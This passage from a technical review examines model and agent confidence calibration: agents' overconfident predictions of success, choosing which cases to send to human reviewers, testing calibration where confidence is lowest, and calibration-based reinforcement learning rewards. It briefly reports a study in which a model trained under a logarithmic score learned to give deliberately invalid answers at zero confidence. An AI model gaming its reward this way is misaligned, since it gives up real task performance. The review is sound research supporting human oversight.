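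Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

#### The asymmetry between failures and successes

Across all models and methods, agents predicted at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of the cases that failed, and less than 30% in only 11% of the cases that succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues call this overconfidence strikingly asymmetric, but the two percentages mostly reflect how high the estimates were in general. An agent that predicted 28% for every task, the average success rate of the three models, would be calibrated. Yet it would predict at least 70% in none of the cases that failed and less than 30% in all of the cases that succeeded, which is an even larger asymmetry in the opposite direction.

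The effect of the asymmetry also depends on how often the agents succeed. At a success rate of 28%, the two percentages work out to about 45 failures with high estimates and 3 successes with low estimates in every 100 tasks. If the success rate were 90% and the percentages stayed the same, there would be about 6 such failures and 10 such successes, so needless reviews would be more common than missed failures.

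#### Doubt during the work

A drop in an agent's confidence partway through a task may be a poor reason for a system to ask for help, because confidence fell in most runs whether or not they later succeeded. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence fell from 67% to 47%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 58% to 17%. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

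A rule that stopped Claude Opus 4.5 whenever its confidence fell would have interrupted almost everything. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 early in the work to 0.64 later.

#### Shift or signal

Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. The agent may have become better at spotting failures, or it may just have lowered all its estimates. To find out, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for successes and for failures.

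| | Fall in estimate, successes (points) | Fall in estimate, failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the improvement was a nearly uniform shift. For the other two models, the larger fall on failures suggests that looking for bugs produced new information, but neither difference was statistically significant.

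The researchers then recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from reported confidence to the observed success rate. The calibration error fell to 0.01, far lower than with the bug-hunting prompt. But the curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC was still 0.58.

The recalibrated estimates could help a manager decide whether to use the agent at all, but they would help little in choosing which work to review. Suppose the estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.58, reviewing the 30 tasks with the lowest estimates would catch about 22 of the 65 failures, while reviewing 30 tasks at random would catch 19 or 20.

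Other agents may rank their work better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, but judged that confidence useful for ranking. Researchers have begun training agents to predict their own failures, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

### Limited reviewer time

If reviewers cannot take every case that would benefit from review, the system has to choose among them. It gets the most from each hour by ranking cases according to

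$$\text{priority} = \frac{(q-p) \times \text{cost of an error}}{\text{time needed for review}}.$$

Suppose claims A and B involve the same amount of money and take equally long to review. On claim A, the model has a 50% chance of being right and the reviewer 60%. On claim B, the model has an 80% chance and the reviewer 95%. The reviewer should take claim B first, although the model is more likely to be wrong about claim A.

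*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking answers by review value with ranking them by risk alone. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the two rankings were nearly tied on the paper's main measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure, but this result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

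Each escalated case also makes later ones wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the decision, so a case worth escalating when reviewers are free may not be when the queue is long.

They also address the problem that a system learns the right answer only for the cases it escalates. If it accepts every answer given at 95% confidence, it cannot detect when those answers become less accurate. Their algorithm estimates accuracy at each confidence level cautiously, using a lower confidence bound, so it keeps escalating until it has enough evidence to trust the model at that level. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, provided that accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the break-even point. A simpler precaution is to send reviewers a small random sample of the confident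 answers, which would also reveal some of the errors that no threshold catches.

Some organisations may prefer to set a limit on errors and let the system work out how much to escalate. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on six benchmarks. Where the system acted at all, it made only 9–12% of the errors it was allowed, and it handled up to 84% of cases without review. Staying so far below the limit is safe, but suggests that the system escalated many cases it could have handled.

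### Measuring the whole workflow

The reliability of a system with human review depends on both the cases it accepts and the cases it sends to people:

$$\text{reliability} = \text{coverage} \times \text{accuracy on accepted cases} + (1-\text{coverage}) \times \text{reviewers' accuracy on the rest}.$$

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to work out how much review an agent needs. The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

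The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent and the other half to test whether the whole workflow was at least 76% reliable. To pass, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval had to reach that target. They assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, without having anyone review them.

| Agent's model | Accuracy without review | AUROC | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
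|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was less useful for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Both workflows overshot the target because each agent reported only a limited set of confidence values, which left few possible thresholds. When Chatrath and colleagues compared the agents at the same estimated reliability of 85%, the difference in review was larger. Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of cases to review, and GPT-5.4 sent 59.2%.

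GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but it failed the test because the estimate's lower bound was too low.

Saturation can make it harder to find a usable threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different confidence values, and on the first half of the cases, no threshold short of reviewing everything met the requirement, which included a five-point safety margin. Chance also played a part, since a threshold that sent only 33.6% of cases to review had a lower bound of 80.8% on the second half, which would have passed the test.

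Besides confidence, the verdict itself was a useful signal. Agents could return "indeterminate" instead of "yes" or "no", and these verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no". When every indeterminate verdict went to a reviewer and a confidence threshold was applied to the rest, reviewers had to check 48.9% of cases on average across a range of reliability targets. With a threshold alone, they had to check 53.0%.

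All these results depend on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right. If they got 80% right, the average share of cases needing review would rise from 53% to 76%. With the thresholds in the table, Claude Sonnet 5's workflow would still pass if reviewers were right on 68% of the cases they received, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right on 81%.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may do worse on escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average. Clinicians who audit patient records may well be more accurate than the volunteers in Sun and colleagues' experiment, who correctly answered 60% of the questions on which the models' confidence was lowest. To find out, a hospital would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases while showing them as much of the model's output as they would normally see.

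## How to measure confidence where it is lowest

A company that uses a model's confidence to decide what to hand over will usually have to test the model's calibration itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. A single overall figure would help little anyway, because it can hide large errors in the least confident answers. Suppose the gap between confidence and accuracy is 3 points for 98% of a model's answers and 40 points for the other 2%, its least confident. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 3.7 points. If the least confident answers were perfectly calibrated, the ECE would still be 2.9 points.

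The following test examines those answers directly:

1. Choose one confidence signal, and write down the exact prompt and scale.
2. Run a pilot of a few hundred questions to see which confidence values the model uses. Then define "low", for example as anything below 80%, and keep to that definition.
3. Collect new questions that resemble the real cases, and rate their difficulty without using the tested model's answers.
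4. Record every reply, including refusals and replies that the software cannot read.
5. Plot the confidence gap, with its sign, at each level of confidence. Make a separate plot by difficulty.
6. Fit a recalibration intercept and slope.
7. Measure AUROC over all the answers, and again within the low band.

Defining "low" confidence before seeing the results prevents a researcher from singling out a band that looks overconfident only by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers in each of ten confidence bands between 50% and 100%, the worst-looking band will still typically show about 6 points of overconfidence.

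### How many questions the test needs

If a model's accuracy in the low band is *p*, the number of answers needed to measure it to within a margin *m*, at 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The number of answers needed is largest when *p* is 50%, where a margin of error of 5 points requires 385 answers. If only 2% of the model's answers fall in the band, the researcher must ask about 19,000 questions to get that many. A margin of 10 points requires 97 answers, or about 4,900 questions.

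Asking fewer questions several times each is a poor substitute, because a model often repeats its mistakes. But the researcher only has to grade the 385 answers in the low band and a random sample of the rest of the 19,000, as long as they weight each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents when calculating overall figures.

A detailed calibration curve takes more data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing medical risk models, cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. The equivalent here is 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. If the model gets 20% of its low-confidence answers right, collecting 200 right ones takes 1,000 answers in the low band alone.

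Very accurate models make this harder because they make few errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, put 524 questions to 20 models and asked each model whether it would keep or withdraw each answer and whether it would bet on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 94% of the time whether it kept or withdrew an answer, but it withdrew too few answers to show whether its choices were informative. It withdrew about 18, 17 of them right, which gives a 95% interval for their accuracy of 73% to nearly 100%. Cacioli suggests that testing models with accuracy above 95% may take 1,000 questions or more.

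### Plotting the gap

When a model uses only a few confidence values, the simplest plot has one point for each value. Sun and colleagues drew each point as a circle sized by the number of answers, so readers can see how little data there is at low confidence. An interval around each point would show this more precisely.

Some researchers leave bins with few observations out of the plot. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), which tests a system for classifying patients' courses of treatment, omits bins with fewer than 200 observations. This avoids misleading points but can remove the low end of the confidence scale. The study counts the same patient again in each round of review, so 200 observations may represent far fewer patients.

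The same study shows why the plot should keep the sign of the gap. The language model was underconfident, but its ECE of 0.278 could be mistaken for dangerous overconfidence because ECE does not include the sign. The model's stated confidence made the remaining errors seem more common than they were, which led to unnecessary review. The error rate it implied did not fall below 5% until people had reviewed 84% of the patients, 21 percentage points later than the actual error rate did.

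ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. For GPT-5.2's answers to the same exam questions, Dai and Wang calculated an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held about the same number of answers. Most of the equal-width bins were empty or nearly empty, and one crowded bin near the top of the scale largely determined the result.

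For the plot by difficulty, it is safest to set the difficulty by construction, as LifeEval does. Otherwise, researchers can estimate it from the accuracy of people or other models. The tested model's own errors are not a valid measure of difficulty, because some of them are bad luck. A perfectly calibrated model that reports 70% confidence on every question would appear overconfident by 70 points on the questions it gets wrong.

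Some of the questions that other models all get wrong will have faulty answer keys. Checking a sample of these questions by hand would show how common this is.

### Fitting an intercept and slope

A method based on a 1958 paper by the statistician D. R. Cox summarises the relationship between confidence and accuracy in two numbers. It uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With *c* for confidence, the researcher fits

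$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{1-P(\text{right})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A calibrated signal has an intercept *α* of 0 and a slope *β* of 1. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a slope above 1 means the estimates are too moderate, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. *COX calibration analysis*, the guide to the calzone software package, points out that the fitted equation can also be used to correct the estimates.

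If a researcher fits the intercept and slope together, the intercept describes answers given at 50% confidence, which a model may never give. It is more useful to fit the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, as *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) does. A negative intercept then means that the model is overconfident overall.

The log-odds slope helps to explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as confidence falls. If a signal overstates the odds of being right by a factor of nine, the intercept is −2.2 and the slope is exactly 1, but the gap in percentage points still widens as confidence falls from the top of the scale. A slope above 1 would indicate compression beyond what inflated odds produce. In the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers, accuracy falls by 2.57 percentage points for each point of confidence,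 but the log-odds slope between 90% and 95% confidence is only about 0.7, so inflated odds account for the widening gap in that range.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of appendicitis in children and was miscalibrated in different ways for different groups of patients. In one group, the intercept was −2.94 and the slope 1.11, so the estimates were far too high but had roughly the right spread. In another group, from Düsseldorf, the intercept was −0.06 and the slope 0.51, so the estimates were about right on average but too extreme. Correcting both the intercept and the slope greatly improved calibration, but the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients. A fair test would fit it on one half of the data and check it on the other.

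A confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers usually replace it with a slightly lower number. The choice of number can change the slope a lot. Suppose a model gets 80% right at 100% confidence and 54% right at 90%, as GPT-4o's line implies. If the researcher replaces 100% with 99.5%, the slope is 0.39. With 99.999999%, the limit in the Pump.fun study, it is 0.07. For whole-number percentages, 99.5% is a reasonable choice, and the researcher should choose the number before seeing the results.

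Neither the intercept nor the slope is enough alone. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 30 of 40 papers treated the slope as a measure of calibration, although a model that inflates all its odds by the same factor has a perfect slope. The test also needs the plot, because the many predictions in the top band dominate the fit, and a good intercept and slope together can therefore hide a badly calibrated low band.

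### Ranking within the low band

AUROC is almost always lower within a narrow band than over the whole scale, even if the signal is equally good everywhere. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Its AUROC is 0.72 overall but only 0.53 among answers between 50% and 60%. Those answers have nearly the same chance of being right, so no signal based on that chance could rank them much better. Ties lower AUROC further, to 0.5 if every answer in the band has the same confidence.

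Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they apply a risk model to a new group of patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart disease model whose AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) reports a simulation in which AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 only because the new patients were more alike.

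Nieboer and colleagues compare the observed AUROC with a benchmark, the AUROC expected if the estimated probabilities were correct. To apply this to a language model, the researcher first recalibrates the model's confidence on separate data, then randomly labels each answer in the low band "right" or "wrong", using the recalibrated confidence as the probability of "right". The benchmark is the average AUROC over at least 100 such simulations.

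If the observed AUROC is close to the benchmark, the narrow range explains the drop. If it is well below the benchmark, the signal ranks answers worse in the low band than its overall performance would suggest. Nieboer and colleagues found both cases when they tested a model that predicts deaths from brain injury on new groups of patients. In one study, the model's AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69. In another, the AUROC was 0.69 but the benchmark was 0.77.

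A small band also needs a confidence interval around its AUROC. The researcher can estimate it by repeatedly drawing questions from the band at random, with replacement, and recalculating AUROC. Phalod did this 2,000 times for each comparison and discarded any draw with only right or only wrong answers, for which AUROC is undefined. If many draws are discarded, the band has too few answers to measure ranking.

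Results for one kind of task may not apply to another. In Cacioli's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.72 overall, but 0.97 on one group of tasks and 0.49 on another. The 0.49 comes from only 72 questions, and the model got 93% of all questions in the test right, so that figure may be based on only about five errors.

### When no threshold lies in between

Models often state so few distinct confidence values that a system can't set its threshold where it needs to. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next threshold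 raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7% of answers. A company that required 98% accuracy would have to use that higher threshold, rejecting another 16% of all answers to gain the missing 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers obtained finer values from the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Their method averages the possible tens digits, weighted by probability, and does the same for the units. If the tens digit has a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit has an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the confidence becomes 87 + 4 = 91%. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy with a rejection rate of only 28.1%.

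The finer values barely improved the signal itself. Averaged over four question sets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed. The method also requires token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

A simpler way to reach a point between two thresholds is to reject, at random, only some of the answers that share a confidence value. About 140 of the film-review answers had the value that caused the jump, and 95% of them were right. Rejecting about 24 of the 140 this way would bring the expected accuracy to 98% at a rejection rate of about 26%. A company might find it hard to justify treating identical scores differently, but the calculation suggests that digit probabilities helped here mainly by breaking ties.

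Coarse values can also distort comparisons between signals. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and use the area under the curve as a score. If they join the points with straight lines, the score includes results that no threshold can produce. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five signals and found that agreement between four samples scored best when the points were joined with straight lines (0.808) but worst when they were joined with steps (0.683).

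By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. Random rejection scored about 0.65 in these tests, so a signal that gave every answer the same confidence would also score about 0.65 if the curve were drawn in steps. If the curve were instead a straight line from 65% accuracy to 100%, the same signal would score about 0.83 and beat all five real signals.

### Answers missing from the data

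Models do not always give confidence in the form requested. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt did not insist on a whole number. They excluded replies in the wrong format from the main experiment. Sun and colleagues lost 10 to 250 of each model's 10,000 answers because the output was cut short or the model gave its confidence in words.

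These losses are a small share of all answers, but they may be concentrated where the model is unsure. If 2% of 10,000 answers fall in the low band, the band holds 200 answers, fewer than the 250 that could be missing in the worst case. If half of those 200 are right and all 250 missing answers belong in the low band, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 22% (if every missing answer was wrong) to 78% (if every one was right). A researcher should report this range, count refusals separately as abstentions, and decide in advance how to convert confidence given as a range or in words into a number.

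Software can also misread the replies it keeps. In Cacioli's test, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 99% of the answers it withdrew and 25% of those it kept, for an AUROC of 0.03. Reversing the signal would give an AUROC of 0.97, far above the best of the other 19 models (0.72). Cacioli treats the result as a severe failure of confidence, but it seems more likely that either the model or the software mixed up the two options. Reading a few dozen replies would probably settle the question.

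### Reading the results

Suppose four models each answer 4,000 open-ended questions. Each gives 200 answers at 40% confidence, 200 at 70%, 1,600 at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. Confidence below 80% counts as low. All four models have a mean confidence of 89%, an accuracy of 76% and a calibration intercept of −1.1 with the slope fixed at 1, so they look identical on these overall measures.

| Model | Right at 40% | Right at 70% | Right at 90% | Right at 95% | Slope | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, low band |
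|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, uniform shift | 18% | 44% | 75% | 86% | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| B, compression | 6% | 28% | 74% | 90% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C, no ranking in the low band | 31% | 31% | 75% | 86% | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| D, no ranking anywhere | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model A inflates the odds of being right threefold at every confidence level. It ranks its answers well, so the insurer can correct for this by recalibrating or raising the threshold. If the insurer needs each accepted answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right, it should accept only those the model rates at 95%. Van Calster and colleagues describe the effect of leaving such an error uncorrected in two British scores for heart disease risk. The scores had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776), but one overestimated risk. At the same 20% threshold, it selected 206 of every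 1,000 men for treatment, while the other selected 110.

Model B has the widest gaps at low confidence, but its confidence is the most useful for deferral. Handing over its 400 low-confidence answers would remove 334 errors and 66 right answers, compared with 276 errors and 124 right answers for model A. Recalibration has to change the slope as well as the intercept. Lowering all the odds by the same factor would turn 40% into 18%, still three times the true figure, and would understate the accuracy of answers given at 95%.

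Model C scores almost the same as model A on every measure except those within the low band. Its AUROC there is 0.50, while the benchmark from its fitted curve is 0.64, so the narrow range does not explain the poor ranking. Handing over the whole band works as well as it does for model A. But if staff can review only 200 of the 400 answers, with model A they would start with the answers at 40% and find 164 errors. With model C, they would find about 138 whichever answers they chose, unless they had another signal.

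Model D's confidence is useless for deferral at any threshold, and recalibration would only change every reported confidence to 76%. The plot by confidence could mislead a reader because it shows the model as underconfident at 40% and overconfident at 95%. The plot by difficulty may still help. If accuracy is much lower on certain types of question, and the system can identify those types in advance, it can defer them without using the model's confidence.

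## Training models to report low confidence

Recalibration can correct the numbers a model reports, but it rarely changes how the answers rank by confidence. Training can change both, because it alters the model that produces the confidence. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model reported 95% confidence or 20%.

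### A reward that depends on confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misstated confidence. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

A right answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

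$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a model gets its highest average score by reporting its true chance of being right. That score is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average at 20% confidence and −0.52 at 95%.

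The reward gives a model a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the usual score but less than 0.01 to this reward, even if the model reports its confidence correctly.

A harsher penalty for confident errors can remove the incentive to be accurate. The *logarithmic score* penalizes a wrong answer by −log(1 − *q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. If this score replaces the squared penalty, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets a reward of 0. A sincere answer with correctly stated confidence gets less unless its chance of being right is above about 65%.

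Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which a model had to predict the next draw from five options. Under the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence and never guessed correctly. Under the squared penalty, it was right 34% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The logarithmic score did not cause this failure on ordinary questions, but it gave no better calibration there than the squared penalty.

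### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one paragraph from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model had to answer each question, discuss what might be wrong with its answer, and then state its confidence.

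The comparisons include the same model trained with the usual score, and a second model of equal size trained to predict which of the first model's answers were right. The unfamiliar questions come from six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
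| Usual score | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual score, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which lowering every confidence score by the same amount could not have done. The model trained with the usual score reported close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, so its stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to check.

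Most of the benefit came from the calibration reward. Asking the model trained with the usual score to discuss its doubts reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped this discussion, and skipping it more than halved the length of its replies.

The size of the improvement depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, the calibration reward gave an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for the usual score. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.23 with the calibration reward and 0.36 with the usual score.

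On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy followed its stated confidence closely across the scale, and it gave many answers a confidence between 40% and 80%. But an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 could still hide large errors in a small low-confidence band.

The results for each unfamiliar set point to a larger problem. The last column of the table shows the Brier score (mean squared error) of a forecast that gives every answer a probability of being correct equal to the set's overall accuracy.

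| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, usual score | ECE, calibration reward | AUROC, calibration reward | Brier score, calibration reward | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
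| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The accuracy and constant-forecast figures are for the model trained with the calibration reward. It was still overconfident on SimpleQA, because underconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE of 0.34 when only 12% of the answers are right. On CommonsenseQA, it had become underconfident. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its mean confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. Its confidence would then have been 15 points higher on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA, while its accuracy was 79 points higher.

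Training therefore seems to have lowered the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions from the top of the scale towards the middle, without making that confidence vary enough with difficulty. Middling confidence suited the training questions, since the model got 44% of a held-out sample right. On four of the six sets, the constant forecast had a lower Brier score than the model. A company would need labelled answers from the new task to make that forecast, but with those answers it could also recalibrate the model and keep the improved ranking.

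### The weight of rare cases

The calibration reward is an average over all training questions, so a large error on rare questions may affect it less than a small error on common ones. Suppose a model's confidence is 50 points too high on 2% of questions and 10 points too high on the other 98%. The average losses are

$$0.02 \times 0.50^2 = 0.005, \qquad 0.98 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0098.$$

Squaring makes the penalty for each rare error 25 times as large as for a common one, but there are 49 times as many common errors. Correcting the common gap therefore reduces the total penalty almost twice as much as correcting the rare gap. With unlimited training, both gaps should close, because reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected penalty on every question. In a limited run, the model may learn to lower its confidence slightly everywhere and remain badly overconfident on the rare questions.

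The simplest remedy is to include more questions that deserve low confidence. These questions contribute as much to the total loss as the rest when they make up about 4% of the training set. At 20%, they contribute 0.05, compared with 0.008 from the rest. Removing paragraphs from HotpotQA had a similar effect because it left the training set with many questions that deserved low confidence.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how training can fail when such examples are missing. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that would otherwise take repeated sampling to estimate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set a target confidence from 5% to 95%. Cacioli then trained the model on examples that paired its most common answer to each question with the target for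 that question.

The preregistered plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all of those with low confidence targets. Almost all the remaining targets were 95%, and the model learned to report 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the project had to stop.

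Cacioli then ran an unregistered test with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with the targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501. On 1,000 new questions, the model reported 5% confidence for 494 and 95% for 498.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% | +18 |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% | −17 |

The model had become underconfident in its least confident answers. Handing those answers over would catch about 384 of roughly 503 errors, but would also withhold 110 right answers. Of the remaining answers, 23% would still be wrong, and a higher threshold could not reduce that because the model gave only two confidence values. Accuracy also stayed 7.5 points lower than before training. On MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC was only 0.616.

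The result is promising but needs to be replicated, since Cacioli changed the method after seeing it fail. The method also requires labelled data, because the targets depend on which sampled answers are right. Agreement among the samples cannot replace the labels, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

### Heavier penalties for errors

Instead of adding hard questions, a developer could make errors count more than right answers. This changes which confidence earns the most. If the squared penalty is *w* times as heavy for wrong answers, the best report satisfies

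$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{w} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Under the heavier penalty, a model scores best by dividing its odds of being right by *w* on every question. With *w* = 4, a model with an 80% chance of being right scores best by reporting 50%. This could offset an existing bias that multiplies the odds by four, but recalibration could do the same without any training. The penalty adds no incentive for the model to rank its answers differently.

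*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a more complicated penalty. The model states one confidence for its reasoning, *r*, and another for its answer, *q*. The penalty subtracts 0.4(*q* − *r*)² from Damani and colleagues' reward when the answer is right and 0.15*r*² when it is wrong. This slightly rewards understatement. A model with a 50% chance of being right does best to report about 47% for its answer, and the best report is never more than three percentage points below the true chance.

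The researchers trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of other questions:

| Model | ECE, calibration reward alone | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, calibration reward alone | AUROC, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved for every model, but ranking improved only for Qwen3-8B, and only slightly. Most of the gain therefore looks like a shift towards lower confidence. When Lee and Lee used only the penalty on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell to 0.15, but its AUROC was 0.53. That penalty applies to confidence in the reasoning and doesn't change which answer confidence maximizes reward, so the model may have learned to report lower confidence in both.

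Lee and Lee also shuffled the RL-ARC confidence scores among Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below the 0.20 that the calibration reward alone achieved without shuffling. They correctly conclude that the gain is not solely due to a different spread of confidence, but the spread seems to account for most of it. On SimpleQA, the RL-ARC models got 10–13% right and their ECEs were still between 0.28 and 0.43, so all three remained overconfident.

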